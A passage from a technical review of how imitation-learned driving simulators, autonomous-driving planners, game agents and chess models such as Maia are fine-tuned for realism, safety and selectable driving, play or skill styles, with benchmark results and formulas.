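Fine-tuning without a collision penalty improved the collision score about 90 per cent as much as fine-tuning with the best penalty. Closed-loop training corrected much of the pretrained model's drift from the recorded paths, and cars that stay in their lanes have fewer collisions. The reward for closeness to the recorded driving also discourages crashes indirectly, since the recorded drivers hardly ever crashed.

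Heavier penalties increased the average error and gave a worse collision score than the moderate penalty. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because collisions are a rare and noisy signal, while distance from the recording gives information at every step.

Reinforcement learning without pretraining scored far below the pretrained model, and even its collision score was lower than that of cars that kept a constant speed (0.345). Fine-tuning raised the pretrained model's overall realism but made its turning and acceleration somewhat less like those in the recordings.

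Making the pretrained model ten times larger helped less than closed-loop fine-tuning. The larger model, with ten million parameters, scored 0.549 before fine-tuning, below the fine-tuned small model. Peng and colleagues also used their models to rank 64 driving planners. Fine-tuning the larger model raised its rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.845 to 0.866. This is limited evidence that the fine-tuned model tests planners better, because the reference ranking came from replayed traffic, which doesn't react to the planner.

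*Apollo World* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between safety and closeness in a newer simulator. Closed-loop supervised fine-tuning reduced the average error from 0.79 to 0.74 metres. Reinforcement learning then cut the collision rate from 1.51 to 0.60 per cent, but the error rose to 0.78 metres.

### Smaller gains from stronger models

Rewarding closeness seems to help a model that drifts badly but do little for one that doesn't. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SMART, a much stronger traffic model, with several rewards. Its realism score was 0.7804 before fine-tuning and 0.7801 after training with a closeness reward, a difference no larger than the standard error of 0.0003. A reward that only penalised collisions and leaving the road lowered the score to 0.7786.

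Ahmadi and colleagues argue that displacement error is a poor guide once a simulated car has left the recorded path. If the car is in a dangerous position, suddenly returning to that path may be the least realistic thing it could do.

They used the benchmark's own realism score as the reward instead. The benchmark gives one score to a whole group of rollouts, so they based each rollout's reward on how the score would change if that rollout were removed. Suppose the recorded driver passed a cyclist, and one of four rollouts passes while three wait. The share that passes would fall from a quarter to zero without the passing rollout, and rise to a third without one of the waiting ones. The passing rollout therefore gets a positive reward and each waiting one a small negative reward. This raised the realism score to 0.7830, a small but statistically clear gain.

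Tian and Goel expected their comparisons to help larger models greatly. Pei and colleagues provide some evidence against this, although they did not test the same ranking. When they applied DPO to a version of SMART that had already been trained in closed loop, realism fell from 0.7734 to 0.7682, and PPO and GRPO lowered it too. Pei and colleagues think DPO and GRPO can shift a good policy towards mediocre rollouts, because both score samples only relative to one another.

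Their own method rewards a rollout only if its realism exceeds 0.77, roughly the model's usual score. It reached 0.7740, and another round of supervised fine-tuning brought it to 0.7746. They ran these tests on 2 per cent of the validation scenes. If scores vary as they did in Ahmadi and colleagues' tests, the standard error is about 0.002. The drop from DPO therefore looks real, but the gains could be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this standard error implies, because they tested every version on the same scenes.

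### Turning safety scores into preferences

A recording shows where a person drove, but not which departures from that path are dangerous. If the driver braked hard for a stopped car, a plan that ends two metres further back is safe, while one that ends two metres further forward may hit the car, even though both have the same displacement error. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen et al., 2025) therefore combines the recording with the rules of NAVSIM, a planning benchmark that scores a plan zero if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

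Their planner chooses among 8,192 fixed paths, which they obtained by grouping similar paths in human driving. They first trained it to match a target distribution. With their settings, the target probability of path a is proportional to

S(a) × exp(−0.1 d(a))

where S(a) is its NAVSIM score and d(a) its distance from the human path, taken over all eight points together. A path with a score of 0.9 and a distance of 10 gets about the same weight as the human path would with a score of 0.33. A path that causes a collision gets none, however closely it follows the human driver.

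This first stage scored 88.8 out of 100, compared with 82.5 for training on the human path alone and 87.2 for training on the rules alone. The rules-only planner made the most progress along the road but also caused the most collisions. Shang and colleagues describe its driving as aggressive and unreasonable, so the human path evidently supplied something the rules left out.

They then applied DPO. For each scene, they sampled 1,024 paths from the planner and used the one with the highest target probability as the preferred example and the one with the lowest as the rejected example. This raised the score to 89.3. But the rejected path may swerve off the road in a way that the planner would rarely produce, so rejecting it teaches the planner little.

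Shang and colleagues got better results by rejecting a path that looked human but was unsafe. From the sampled paths with a NAVSIM score below 0.3, they rejected the one nearest to the human path, which raised the final score to 90.0, compared with 89.7 when they rejected the one nearest to the preferred path. In the scenes they illustrate, the tuned planner slowed down earlier and took corners more smoothly. Its average progress did not fall, so the extra caution was probably confined to the scenes that needed it.

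In a closed-loop simulator, the planner successfully completed 30.6 per cent of routes, compared with 30.0 per cent for an older method. The team did not report a closed-loop result without DPO, so it is unclear how much of DPO's benefit carries over to driving in which errors can accumulate.

Preference pairs use only two of the paths sampled in each scene. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead labels individual paths as good or bad. The method scores each of the planner's 256 paths on safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the human path. Paths that score above one threshold count as good, those below a lower threshold count as bad, and those in between serve as a reference group.

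The training loss is 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good path and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one. r is the logarithm of the ratio of the path's new probability to its old one, z is the average of r over the reference group of middling paths, and σ is the sigmoid function, which DPO also uses. Minimising the loss raises the probability of good paths and lowers that of bad ones, relative to the reference group.

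This raised the planner's NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. Chen and colleagues always combined the labels with direct training on the scores, so their results don't separate the two effects. Their planner uses only cameras, whereas DriveDPO, which had reached 90.0 a year earlier, also used laser distance measurements.

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats how to build pairs as the central decision in this kind of training. The methods it lists differ mainly in where the pairs come from. For example, one builds them from takeovers, and another has a vision-language model judge the rollouts.

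### When the recorded path was one of several good ones

All these methods use the recording to decide what counts as good driving, yet Waymo acknowledges that each starting situation has only one recorded future. Suppose that 70 per cent of drivers wait behind a cyclist and 30 per cent pass, and that both choices are safe. A model that copies these proportions will typically produce about 45 waiting and 19 passing rollouts out of 64. If the recorded driver waited, the 16 nearest rollouts will probably all wait and the 16 farthest will all pass. If the driver passed, the comparisons will favour passing instead.

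Over many such scenes, waiting wins 70 per cent of the comparisons. DPO treats this as a preference for waiting, although it only reflects how many drivers waited and how many passed. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of waiting by (7/3)¹⁰, or almost 4,800, and passing nearly disappears. Real training stops well before that point, and the effect of Tian and Goel's loss may be weaker, but the model still shifts towards waiting. A developer who later wanted a car that passes cyclists would have fewer examples to select from.

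The realism score may not show the loss. If waiting and passing involve clearly different speeds, the speed score for this driver is roughly the share of rollouts that match the recorded choice. A model that waits 70% of the time, as humans do, averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always waits averages 0.70. This effect is weaker in crowded scenes because the formula takes a geometric mean over the road users in a scene.

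DriveDPO gives some weight to good paths that differ from the recorded one, but less as the distance between them grows. Chen and colleagues label only the quarter of paths nearest to the human one, so a safe overtake may get no label if the recorded driver waited. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) describes a planner that learns from several high-scoring paths in each scene. It excludes paths that don't fit a policy trained on the recorded path, so the recording still limits which paths the planner learns from.

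According to *SimWAM* (2026), one of Waymo's newer benchmarks compares each plan with three reference paths that people have rated from 0 to 10, so a plan can score well by resembling any highly rated path. *VL-DPO* (2026) reports a score of 7.29 on this measure for a pretrained model. Training on a vision-language model's comparisons raised the score to 7.44, but also increased the displacement error from 3.1 to 3.8 metres. Cloning the path that people rated highest gave 7.84, and adding comparisons based on the human ratings gave 8.01. Both of these approaches need the human labels that the other methods were designed to avoid.

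### The benchmarks in 2026

Waymo is holding no formal competitions in 2026, though its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. Scores on the sim-agents benchmark have levelled off, and eight methods that Pei and colleagues compared in 2025 scored between 0.7814 and 0.7858. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that flaws in the score may partly explain the levelling off.

Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, tested this with an imaginary driver who follows the recorded paths exactly but never crashes or leaves the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would have been 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, because the recordings contain errors and a driver who avoids the supposed accidents in them loses marks. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road. Cornelisse considers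 nearly all the collisions to be labelling mistakes. The same mistakes would presumably distort a ranking like Tian and Goel's, which gives collisions the greatest weight.

Ranking real models by realism can also give a different order from ranking them by safety. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitation model had the highest realism score but collided more often than agents trained by self-play.

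Scores on NAVSIM's first version are still rising. *SUV* (2026) lists 90.8 as the best result among the learned planners it compares and 94.8 for the human drivers. DriveZero has already passed the human score. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a planner directly for the score. Tuning on the training scenes raised the planner's score from 88.3 to 89.7, while tuning on the test scenes raised it to 94.8, level with the human drivers. The test-scene result shows that the planner can learn high-scoring paths for particular scenes, but only the training-scene result measures how well it handles new ones.

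*S2Planner* (2026) notes that NAVSIM's first version judges a single four-second plan, which the planner cannot revise along the way. The second version adds lane keeping, traffic lights and driving direction to the score, and *SimWAM* reports 90.3 for the human drivers. The second version's harder test set has a second stage with traffic that reacts. According to *Adaptive-WAM* (2026), the second version also does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the recorded human driver broke in the same scene. This prevents unfair penalties where crossing a line was sensible, but it also excuses a planner for repeating a human mistake.

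## One model that takes the style as an input

TrajHF turns a general planner into an aggressive one, so a carmaker offering three styles would have to tune three planners. The alternative is conditioning, which gives one policy an extra input, z, that represents the style. Whoever runs the model can then change z between journeys or during one. The cloning loss becomes the average of −log P_θ(a | s, z), where z describes how the person who took action a was driving or playing.

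A model given only the road scene can't predict whether a driver behind a cyclist will wait or pass. If the style input z separates drivers who wait from drivers who pass, the model can predict the choice. Setting z to the passing style then makes the model pass every time, though it can still wait if z is changed.

This works only if z describes the driver and not the traffic, and if the recordings include the requested style in the current situation. Developers have used labels, numbers, questionnaire answers and written requests as z, and chess programs use a player's rating.

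### Three labels for real driving

The simplest input is a label. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 30,000 clips of real driving in Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. The researchers sorted the clips into 11 types of road situation and wrote labelling rules for each type. For example, a sudden lane change with little room behind counts as aggressive. A vision-language model also classified each clip.

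The two methods often gave different labels. The team labelled a clip aggressive if either method classified it as aggressive, conservative only if both classified it as conservative, and normal otherwise. The amount of each style in the data therefore depends partly on this labelling rule. For example, if each method classified 20 per cent of clips as aggressive and 20 per cent as conservative, and they agreed on half of each, the dataset would contain 30 per cent aggressive clips and 10 per cent conservative ones.

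The style label seems to have made only a small difference to the planner. Hao and colleagues adapted NAVSIM's score to measure comfort, progress and time to collision against the requested style. Their best planner scored 84.1 when it received each clip's own label, and between 83.0 and 83.9 when it received the same label for every clip.

One possible reason is that the labels partly describe the traffic. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that when a car is barely moving, its style label reflects the scene more than the driver. If many clips labelled conservative come from queues, a planner trained on them learns to associate conservative driving with queuing, which is wrong for an open road.

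Their solution was to replace the human drivers with six existing planners, because software can drive exactly the same scenes six times. For each of these teachers, they trained a small set of additional weights that made one shared planner imitate it. If h₀(x) is the shared planner's internal description of scene x and h_p(x) is the description with teacher p's weights added, the part that draws the path receives

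c = h₀(x) + α(h_p(x) − h₀(x))

The user sets α from 0 (no added style) to 1 (full imitation) and can blend teachers. Zheng and colleagues measured harshness from acceleration, braking and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), on a scale where the typical human driver scores 0. With α at 1, the six styles' harshness ranged from 0.05 to 3.24. Their NAVSIM scores ranged from 0.900 to 0.941, and a 60/40 blend of the harshest and gentlest styles reached 0.954, above the human drivers' 0.948. The planner draws 16 paths for each scene and a separate program selects one by predicted score, which probably helps every style score well.

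However, these styles come from six programs, not from human drivers. Four of the programs have a harshness below 0.2, and the other two drive far more harshly than the typical person. The shared planner got its basic training from human driving, which also set the zero point on the scale.

### A slider for aggressiveness

A passenger may want the car to be slightly bolder, which three labels can't express. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) represented style as a number from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). They recorded people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and told them to vary their style deliberately. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, for example, a driver might go without slowing down or wait until the road was clear. The recordings therefore cover both styles in the same situations, but the drivers were only acting aggressively because they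 were told to.

A network learns the style value V(s, a) from pairs of recorded actions, using the Bradley-Terry model. In each pair, a scoring rule picks the more aggressive action, whether or not it is the better one. The rule gives points for speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for closeness to that vehicle and for straying from the lane. The network therefore learns to rank driving as the rule does, although a developer could replace the rule with human judgements.

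People also differ in ways unrelated to aggressiveness, such as how they adjust the steering wheel on a roundabout. Liu and colleagues use a second code to capture these differences during training and set it to zero when the car drives. This code contributed much of the improvement. The table shows the average share of the route that each version completed safely in 20 random simulated scenarios.

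| Version | Route completed |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 51.0% |
| Style value, no second code | 62.1% |
| Second code, no style control | 83.4% |
| Second code with three discrete styles | 78.6% |
| Second code with a continuous style value | 92.1% |

The results varied widely between scenarios, and there were only 20 of them. The continuous value's lead over the discrete styles is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also attribute some of the safety to the ability to adjust the style during a drive, which makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed.

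They acknowledge that the same slider position can feel different from scene to scene. It might mean full acceleration from a standstill in one scene and a slow turn at a junction in another. The scoring rule may be partly responsible because it rewards raw speed, and even a reckless turn is usually slower than ordinary driving on a straight road.

### Thirty drivers and what they ask for

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) gives a planner both a profile of the driver and a written request such as "I'm late for work". The profile represents the driver's long-term habits, and the request expresses what the driver wants today.

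Thirty participants filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove the same 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, including overtaking, merging, crossing junctions and dealing with pedestrians. Because the scenarios were the same for everyone, differences in driving should mostly reflect the driver.

The next step was to connect the questionnaires to the driving. One network turns a profile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. Contrastive learning trains them to give similar embeddings to a profile and a stretch of driving that belong to the same person. For driving by person m, the loss is

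L = −log [exp(sim(p_m, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(pⱼ, b)/τ)]

where b is the embedding of the driving, pⱼ is the embedding of person j's profile, sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the driving matches its own profile better than everyone else's. With 25 drivers, random guessing gives a loss of ln 25, or about 3.2.

The planner then receives the profile embedding, and GRPO rewards it for acting as that driver did. To keep the drivers distinct, Wang and colleagues also give the planner the least similar driver's profile in the same scenes, with a target action rescaled by the ratio of the two drivers' average actions.

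For requests, the reward is a weighted sum:

r = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. Efficiency is highest at a preferred speed and decreases as the speed moves away from it. A language model proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each request and scenario, and experts review them. When the request is for aggressive driving, the language model proposes a higher preferred speed, more weight on efficiency and a lower time-to-collision threshold.

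The table compares the planner before this training, after training with fixed weights, and after training with weights that depend on the request. The driving score runs from 0 to 100, and success is the share of test routes the planner completed.

| Planner | Request | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Aggressive | 7.66 | 5.39 | 78.6 | 65.8% |
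| | Neutral | 7.37 | 5.22 | 78.2 | 65.9% |
| | Conservative | 7.21 | 5.29 | 78.2 | 65.6% |
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 7.86 | 5.29 | 82.2 | 71.0% |
| | Neutral | 7.66 | 5.17 | 82.0 | 70.6% |
| | Conservative | 7.75 | 5.37 | 81.5 | 71.1% |
| Weights set by request | Aggressive | 7.72 | 6.01 | 79.5 | 67.4% |
| | Neutral | 6.34 | 5.43 | 82.0 | 71.0% |
| | Conservative | 6.18 | 5.26 | 82.7 | 71.6% |

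With fixed weights, the styles drove almost alike, with the conservative planner only 0.11 m/s slower than the aggressive one. The safety and comfort thresholds still depended on the requested style, but a path that met both the strict and the loose threshold got the same reward under either. Letting the weights vary widened the gap to 1.54 m/s but lowered the aggressive style's driving score by about three points.

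Most of that gap came from slowing the neutral and conservative styles. The aggressive planner was hardly faster than before training, and slightly slower than the aggressive planner with fixed weights, although it accelerated harder. The neutral and conservative styles differed by only 0.16 m/s, so the three requests gave two clearly different speeds.

Profiles had a larger effect than requests. Among the ten drivers for whom Wang and colleagues report averages, the planner's speed ranged from 5.57 to 8.77 m/s depending on whose profile it received. A request then shifted the speed from that starting point. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive request raised the planner's speed from 4.61 to 4.97 m/s with one cautious driver's profile, still far below the 8.06 m/s it reached with a bolder driver's profile and no request. With the bolder profile, an aggressive request raised the speed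 to 9.58 m/s, and the driving score fell from 95 to 84.

To check whether the planner resembled the right person, the team grouped the drivers by their recordings and tested whether each rollout landed in its driver's group. It did on 11 of 12 routes (92 per cent) for two drivers from the training set, and on 10 of 12 (83 per cent) for two drivers unseen by the planner. The result for unseen drivers is interesting because the planner had only their profiles. But the test can't distinguish between two people in the same group, and five unseen drivers are too few to establish how well a questionnaire predicts driving.

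The planner's initial training included little human variety. It came from SimLingo, a model that learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data. GRPO can only reinforce differences that appear in its samples, so Wang and colleagues created some by adding an output that adjusts the planned speed and steering up or down by fixed amounts. The styles therefore came largely from the designed rewards and the 30 drivers, and the experiment provides little evidence about selecting styles from a large mixture of human driving.

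### Separate output layers for separate styles

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Drive As You Like*, started with a diffusion planner trained to imitate recorded driving. They made four copies of its output layer and left one, the base, unchanged. They tuned each of the others using GRPO, with a reward based on average speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance, weighted differently for each style. A language model picks the layer based on the passenger's request, and three such models chose correctly for about 97 per cent of 1,000 test requests.

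This is a crude form of conditioning, because the style input acts as a switch. But training one style can't damage another, since the rest of the network stays frozen.

| Output layer | Speed (m/s) | Jerk (m/s³) | Closed-loop score, Val14 | Closed-loop score, Test14 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.59 | 2.66 | 88.7 | 87.2 | 0.85% |
| Aggressive | 12.50 | 2.43 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 1.20% |
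| Conservative | 9.57 | 2.58 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 0.90% |
| Comfortable | 11.03 | 1.85 | 88.7 | 81.3 | 1.10% |

Val14 and Test14 are two sets of test scenes from nuPlan, a planning benchmark. The speeds differ clearly and the comfortable layer is the smoothest, but all three styles lost points on Test14. The conservative layer lost 11, nearly as many as the aggressive one. The collision figures come from open-loop tests on 2,000 scenes, so the base layer had 17 collisions and the aggressive layer had 24, a difference that could be chance.

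Another of the team's experiments suggests that some of the lost points come from the training itself, not from the change in style. The team tuned a conservative layer with two different rewards. The first directly favoured low speed and gentle acceleration. Over 20 passes through the data, it cut the average speed from 5.02 to 4.06 m/s and the planning score from 93 to 62. The second combined the same aims with general goals such as safety and efficiency. It barely changed the average speed, which ended at 4.94 m/s, but the score still fell to 79.

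Stopping early avoids much of the damage. After three passes with the direct reward, the planner's speed had fallen by about a third of its eventual reduction, and its score had dropped by only two points. The algorithm also matters. With the same rewards but plain REINFORCE updates, the score was 61 after three passes and below 20 after ten.

### Copying one person

A driver who fits none of the preset styles could have a personal output layer. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 people in CARLA on the same four routes, each about a kilometre long. Everyone drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice. The repeated runs make it possible to separate how much one person varies between runs from how much people differ from each other, which most driving datasets don't allow.

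The team summarised each run with the ten statistics that differed most between drivers, then compared the distributions of these statistics on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Runs by the same person averaged 0.941, and runs by different people averaged 0.681.

They then tuned a pretrained planner for each driver. A separate network learned to compute the ten statistics from a path and a map of the scene. Training adjusted the part of the planner that predicts paths until the statistics of those paths matched the driver's, without requiring the planner to reproduce any particular path.

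Similarity to the driver rose from 0.665 to 0.680, compared with 0.676 for direct fine-tuning on the driver's recordings. The gain was consistent enough across drivers to be statistically significant, but it closed only about 5 per cent of the gap to 0.941. On this measure, the personal planner was about as similar to its driver as another person would be. The planner had first learned from recordings of a program, so some of the remaining gap may reflect differences between the planner and human drivers in general.

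In a separate comparison of training methods, the team's approach reached 0.706, compared with 0.681 for behaviour cloning, 0.680 for preference learning and 0.659 for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the recordings. Preference learning had no advantage over cloning here, perhaps because the target was a known driver whose recordings already showed the right behaviour.

Dong and colleagues also tuned three planners, one each on aggressive, normal and conservative driving, and gave each person the closest match. The matched planners averaged between 0.61 and 0.62, below even the untuned planner, so such coarse labels evidently fit individuals badly.

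After personal tuning, the driving score on the team's own routes rose from 58 to 70, and the success rate stayed above 98 per cent. The planner's style had become only slightly more like each driver's, so these results don't show that a close copy of a driver's style would be as safe.

### Labelling recorded play

Game studios could add style labels to their large archives of recorded play. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, developed a method for this at the game publisher Ubisoft and the University of Angers. "Offline" means that the agent learns from recordings, without practising in the game.

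The labels come from short programs. One program might measure the average speed over a brief window of play around each action and return "slow", "medium" or "fast". A single label for a whole match would miss changes within it, since a player can creep through one room and charge through the next.

Cloning with these labels as an input runs into the coverage problem. Suppose a character is lying on the ground and the user asks for "fast". In the recordings, fast characters are already on their feet, so the training data has no examples of this combination. But other recordings, labelled "slow", show characters getting up, and others show standing characters starting to run. A policy that could join these pieces would make the character get up and then run.

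Petitbois and colleagues do this by treating the style as a reward. Every recorded step earns 1 if its label matches the requested style and 0 if it doesn't. During training, the program pairs each step with styles chosen at random from the dataset, including styles the player wasn't showing. It learns Q(s, a, z), the total future reward for style z after taking action a in situation s, and V(s, z), a high estimate of the total that good recorded actions achieve from the same situation. The difference between them is the style advantage, A_style. For example, getting up has a high advantage for "fast" because it makes running possible.

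The policy then clones the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(βA_style), where β here sets how strongly the advantage counts. This has the same form as the reweighting formula for fine-tuning, but it weights recorded actions instead of the pretrained model's samples. The recordings no longer have to show the requested style in the starting situation, but they still have to contain every step of some path from that situation to the style.

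Performance comes in through a second advantage, A_task, which measures how much an action helps with the task itself. Adding the two together would let a large task advantage override the style, so the method uses

A = A_style + σ(A_style) × A_task

where σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose a character has to move quickly while keeping its head low, and standing up to run has a task advantage of 3 and a style advantage of −2. The plain sum is +1, which favours standing up. With the sigmoid, the task advantage counts for only 12 per cent of its value and the total is −1.6, so the policy largely ignores the action. Among actions that suit the style, the task advantage counts almost fully and the policy prefers the effective ones. A task advantage above about 17 would still win, so the protection is strong but not absolute.

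In tests with a simulated running robot, the agent showed the requested style 78 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for cloning with labels. With a humanoid figure that starts on the ground, the figures were 84 and 47 per cent. Adding the task advantage improved performance in nearly all the tests and worsened the match to the requested style in only one.

Scripted or trained agents, rather than human players, produced all of these recordings, with deliberate variation in traits such as speed and posture. Human recordings would probably be harder to learn from, because some styles would be rare and the method samples training styles in proportion to how often they occur. The labelling programs also limit the method to styles that someone can define in code.

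### Styles that designers write as rewards

Sony's *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* skips the recordings. In Horizon Forbidden West, the agent's reward is

r = r_task + Σᵢ θᵢ rᵢ

where r_task rewards winning the fight and each rᵢ rewards one of 18 styles, such as using traps or a particular weapon. The weights θ are also an input to the agent, so it learns what to do for each setting. In most training fights, only one style is active, and its weight varies across the whole range. The training program also re-scores each stored step as if the agent had received other requests, much as Petitbois and colleagues pair recorded steps with other styles. Without this re-scoring, both the win rate and the match to the requested style dropped significantly.

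Because the agent learns the whole range of weights, a designer can choose the balance between style and winning after training. With melee (close combat with a spear), the win rate falls from nearly 100 per cent to 40 per cent as the agent follows the style more strictly. The lower figure seems to be an extreme, since the agent still won 83 per cent of its fights in the main tests, where the weight was about 95 per cent of its maximum and the agent dealt 90 per cent of its damage by melee. An agent trained only on melee won 86 per cent, so most of the loss at that setting probably comes from fighting large machines with a spear rather than from learning many styles at once.

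There is a similar trade-off in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The agent can make its fuel or tyres last up to 60 per cent longer before a pit stop, but at the most careful setting it loses two to three seconds a lap, which a strategist might accept. In both games the task reward stays in place throughout training, which may be why the losses seem more attributable to the style itself than they do in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

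The agent also changed styles quickly, taking an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, to switch weapons after a request. It could usually combine two requests, although its training had rarely included this. When the designers asked for a weapon or trap together with a type of ammunition, the requested weapon or trap did the most damage in 15 of 16 combinations.

The weakness is that the agent does what the reward measures. One style rewards removing parts from enemy machines. A skilled player might detach them by aiming at the joints, but the reward also counts destroyed parts, so the agent fired explosives that blew off several at once. The paper calls this a crude strategy. Recordings of people removing parts would have shown how they do it, including habits that nobody thought to put in the reward.

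Human data also shows which traits occur together. Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, trained agents for a small team game without human data. They described a style by six numbers between 0 and 1, covering traits such as aggressiveness, cooperation and mobility, and rewarded the agent for moving its statistics closer to a target. They had no recordings from which to choose realistic targets, so they drew targets uniformly from the whole range. As a result, the agent also practised styles that no person shows and some that are impossible to achieve.

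Uniform sampling gives rare styles as much practice as common ones, an advantage that recordings lack. The Horizon agent likewise usually draws its active style with equal probability from the 18. In StyleDrive, by contrast, most clips are normal, so the less common styles have fewer examples to learn from.

Cilan and Özgövde propose using data from human players after training. A studio could calculate a player's six numbers from as little as one session and give them to the agent, which could then stand in if the player lost connection. The agent matched traits based on scoring most accurately, and cooperation and mobility less well. Even if it matched all six perfectly, its movements might not look human, because nothing in its training rewarded that.

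## Selecting a skill level in chess

Every rated game on Lichess, a free chess website with a public archive, comes with both players' ratings, so researchers don't need to create their own skill labels, whereas those selecting a driving style first had to decide what counted as aggressive. Researchers can also have a trained model play against people and calculate its rating, which shows directly whether it plays at the level they asked for.

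### What a rating measures

In the Elo system, a player who is d points ahead of an opponent should score, on average,

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. This is the Bradley-Terry model with ratings in place of rewards, so each rating sums up a long series of comparisons that nobody had to collect specially. Lichess uses a descendant of Elo's system. In 2020 its average rating was 1525, with 5 per cent of players below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000.

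McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose chess because players have skill ratings and data is plentiful, with over a billion games played online in 2019 alone. Chess programs also play far better than any human, so lack of playing strength need not limit which human levels they can imitate. Ratings from different game speeds need some care, however. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), an 1800 rating in rapid games on Lichess means a significantly weaker player than an 1800 rating in blitz, which is faster.

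The usual test is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. Researchers usually leave out the first few moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They don't expect a score near 100 per cent, because players with the same rating can choose different moves. If 60 per cent of 1500-rated players would capture a pawn in some position and 40 per cent would retreat, the best possible prediction is right 60 per cent of the time.

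### One network for each level

Before 2020, the standard way to produce a weaker opponent was to limit how many moves ahead a chess engine could search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish weakened in this way. The versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and all of them predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. A weakened engine may lose as often as a weak player, but it makes different mistakes. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46 per cent of human moves, and each version was about equally accurate for players of every level.

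Their own program, Maia, uses the same kind of convolutional network as Leela but learns by behaviour cloning. They sorted Lichess games into rating bands 100 points wide, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each of the nine bands. Each network predicted moves most accurately for players near its own level. The 1100 network's accuracy peaked at 50.8 per cent, on players in the 1200s, and the 1900 network's at 52.9 per cent, on players in the 1900s. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did.

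The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, so even a large change of level affects only about one move in three. The moves of networks closer in level matched in up to 79 per cent of positions.

### Both players' ratings in one network

Because the nine networks were trained separately, their predictions can vary erratically between rating levels. In the same position, the 1300 network might predict the right move, the 1400 network a blunder, and the 1500 network the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

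A convolutional network first turns the board into a set of feature maps. Attention layers then combine these maps, deciding how much weight each one gets by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W

Here Q holds the queries computed from the board, e_a and e_o are learned embeddings of the player's and the opponent's rating bands, ⊕ joins the two end to end, and W is a learned matrix. The model can therefore attend to different features of the same board at different ratings. Including the opponent's rating lets the model learn, for instance, that people play more cautiously against someone stronger. Tang and colleagues trained on rapid games and gave extra weight to uneven pairings, which are rare. The training data contained 9.15 billion positions, according to Siu and Istead's *UniMaia* (2026).

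Averaged over three skill groups, Maia-2 predicted 53.3 per cent of players' moves, compared with 51.4 per cent for the best single Maia network. Part of that gain comes from comparing Maia-2 with the same Maia network in every group. Using the best Maia network for each group raises the Maia average to 52.4 per cent. The improvement in consistency was larger. Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27 per cent of sampled positions, compared with 1 per cent for the original networks.

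In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside the Maia-2 network when it is set to a low rating. They used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low settings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal numbers. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting.

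They then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal states into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14 to 83 per cent. It still reached 80 per cent when they trained the new layer only on internal states from the highest setting. The low setting evidently leaves most of the relevant information in place and changes how the network uses it. Because the concepts all describe the current board, the experiment can't show whether a low setting also weakens any planning ahead.

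### Ratings as a scale, with thinking time

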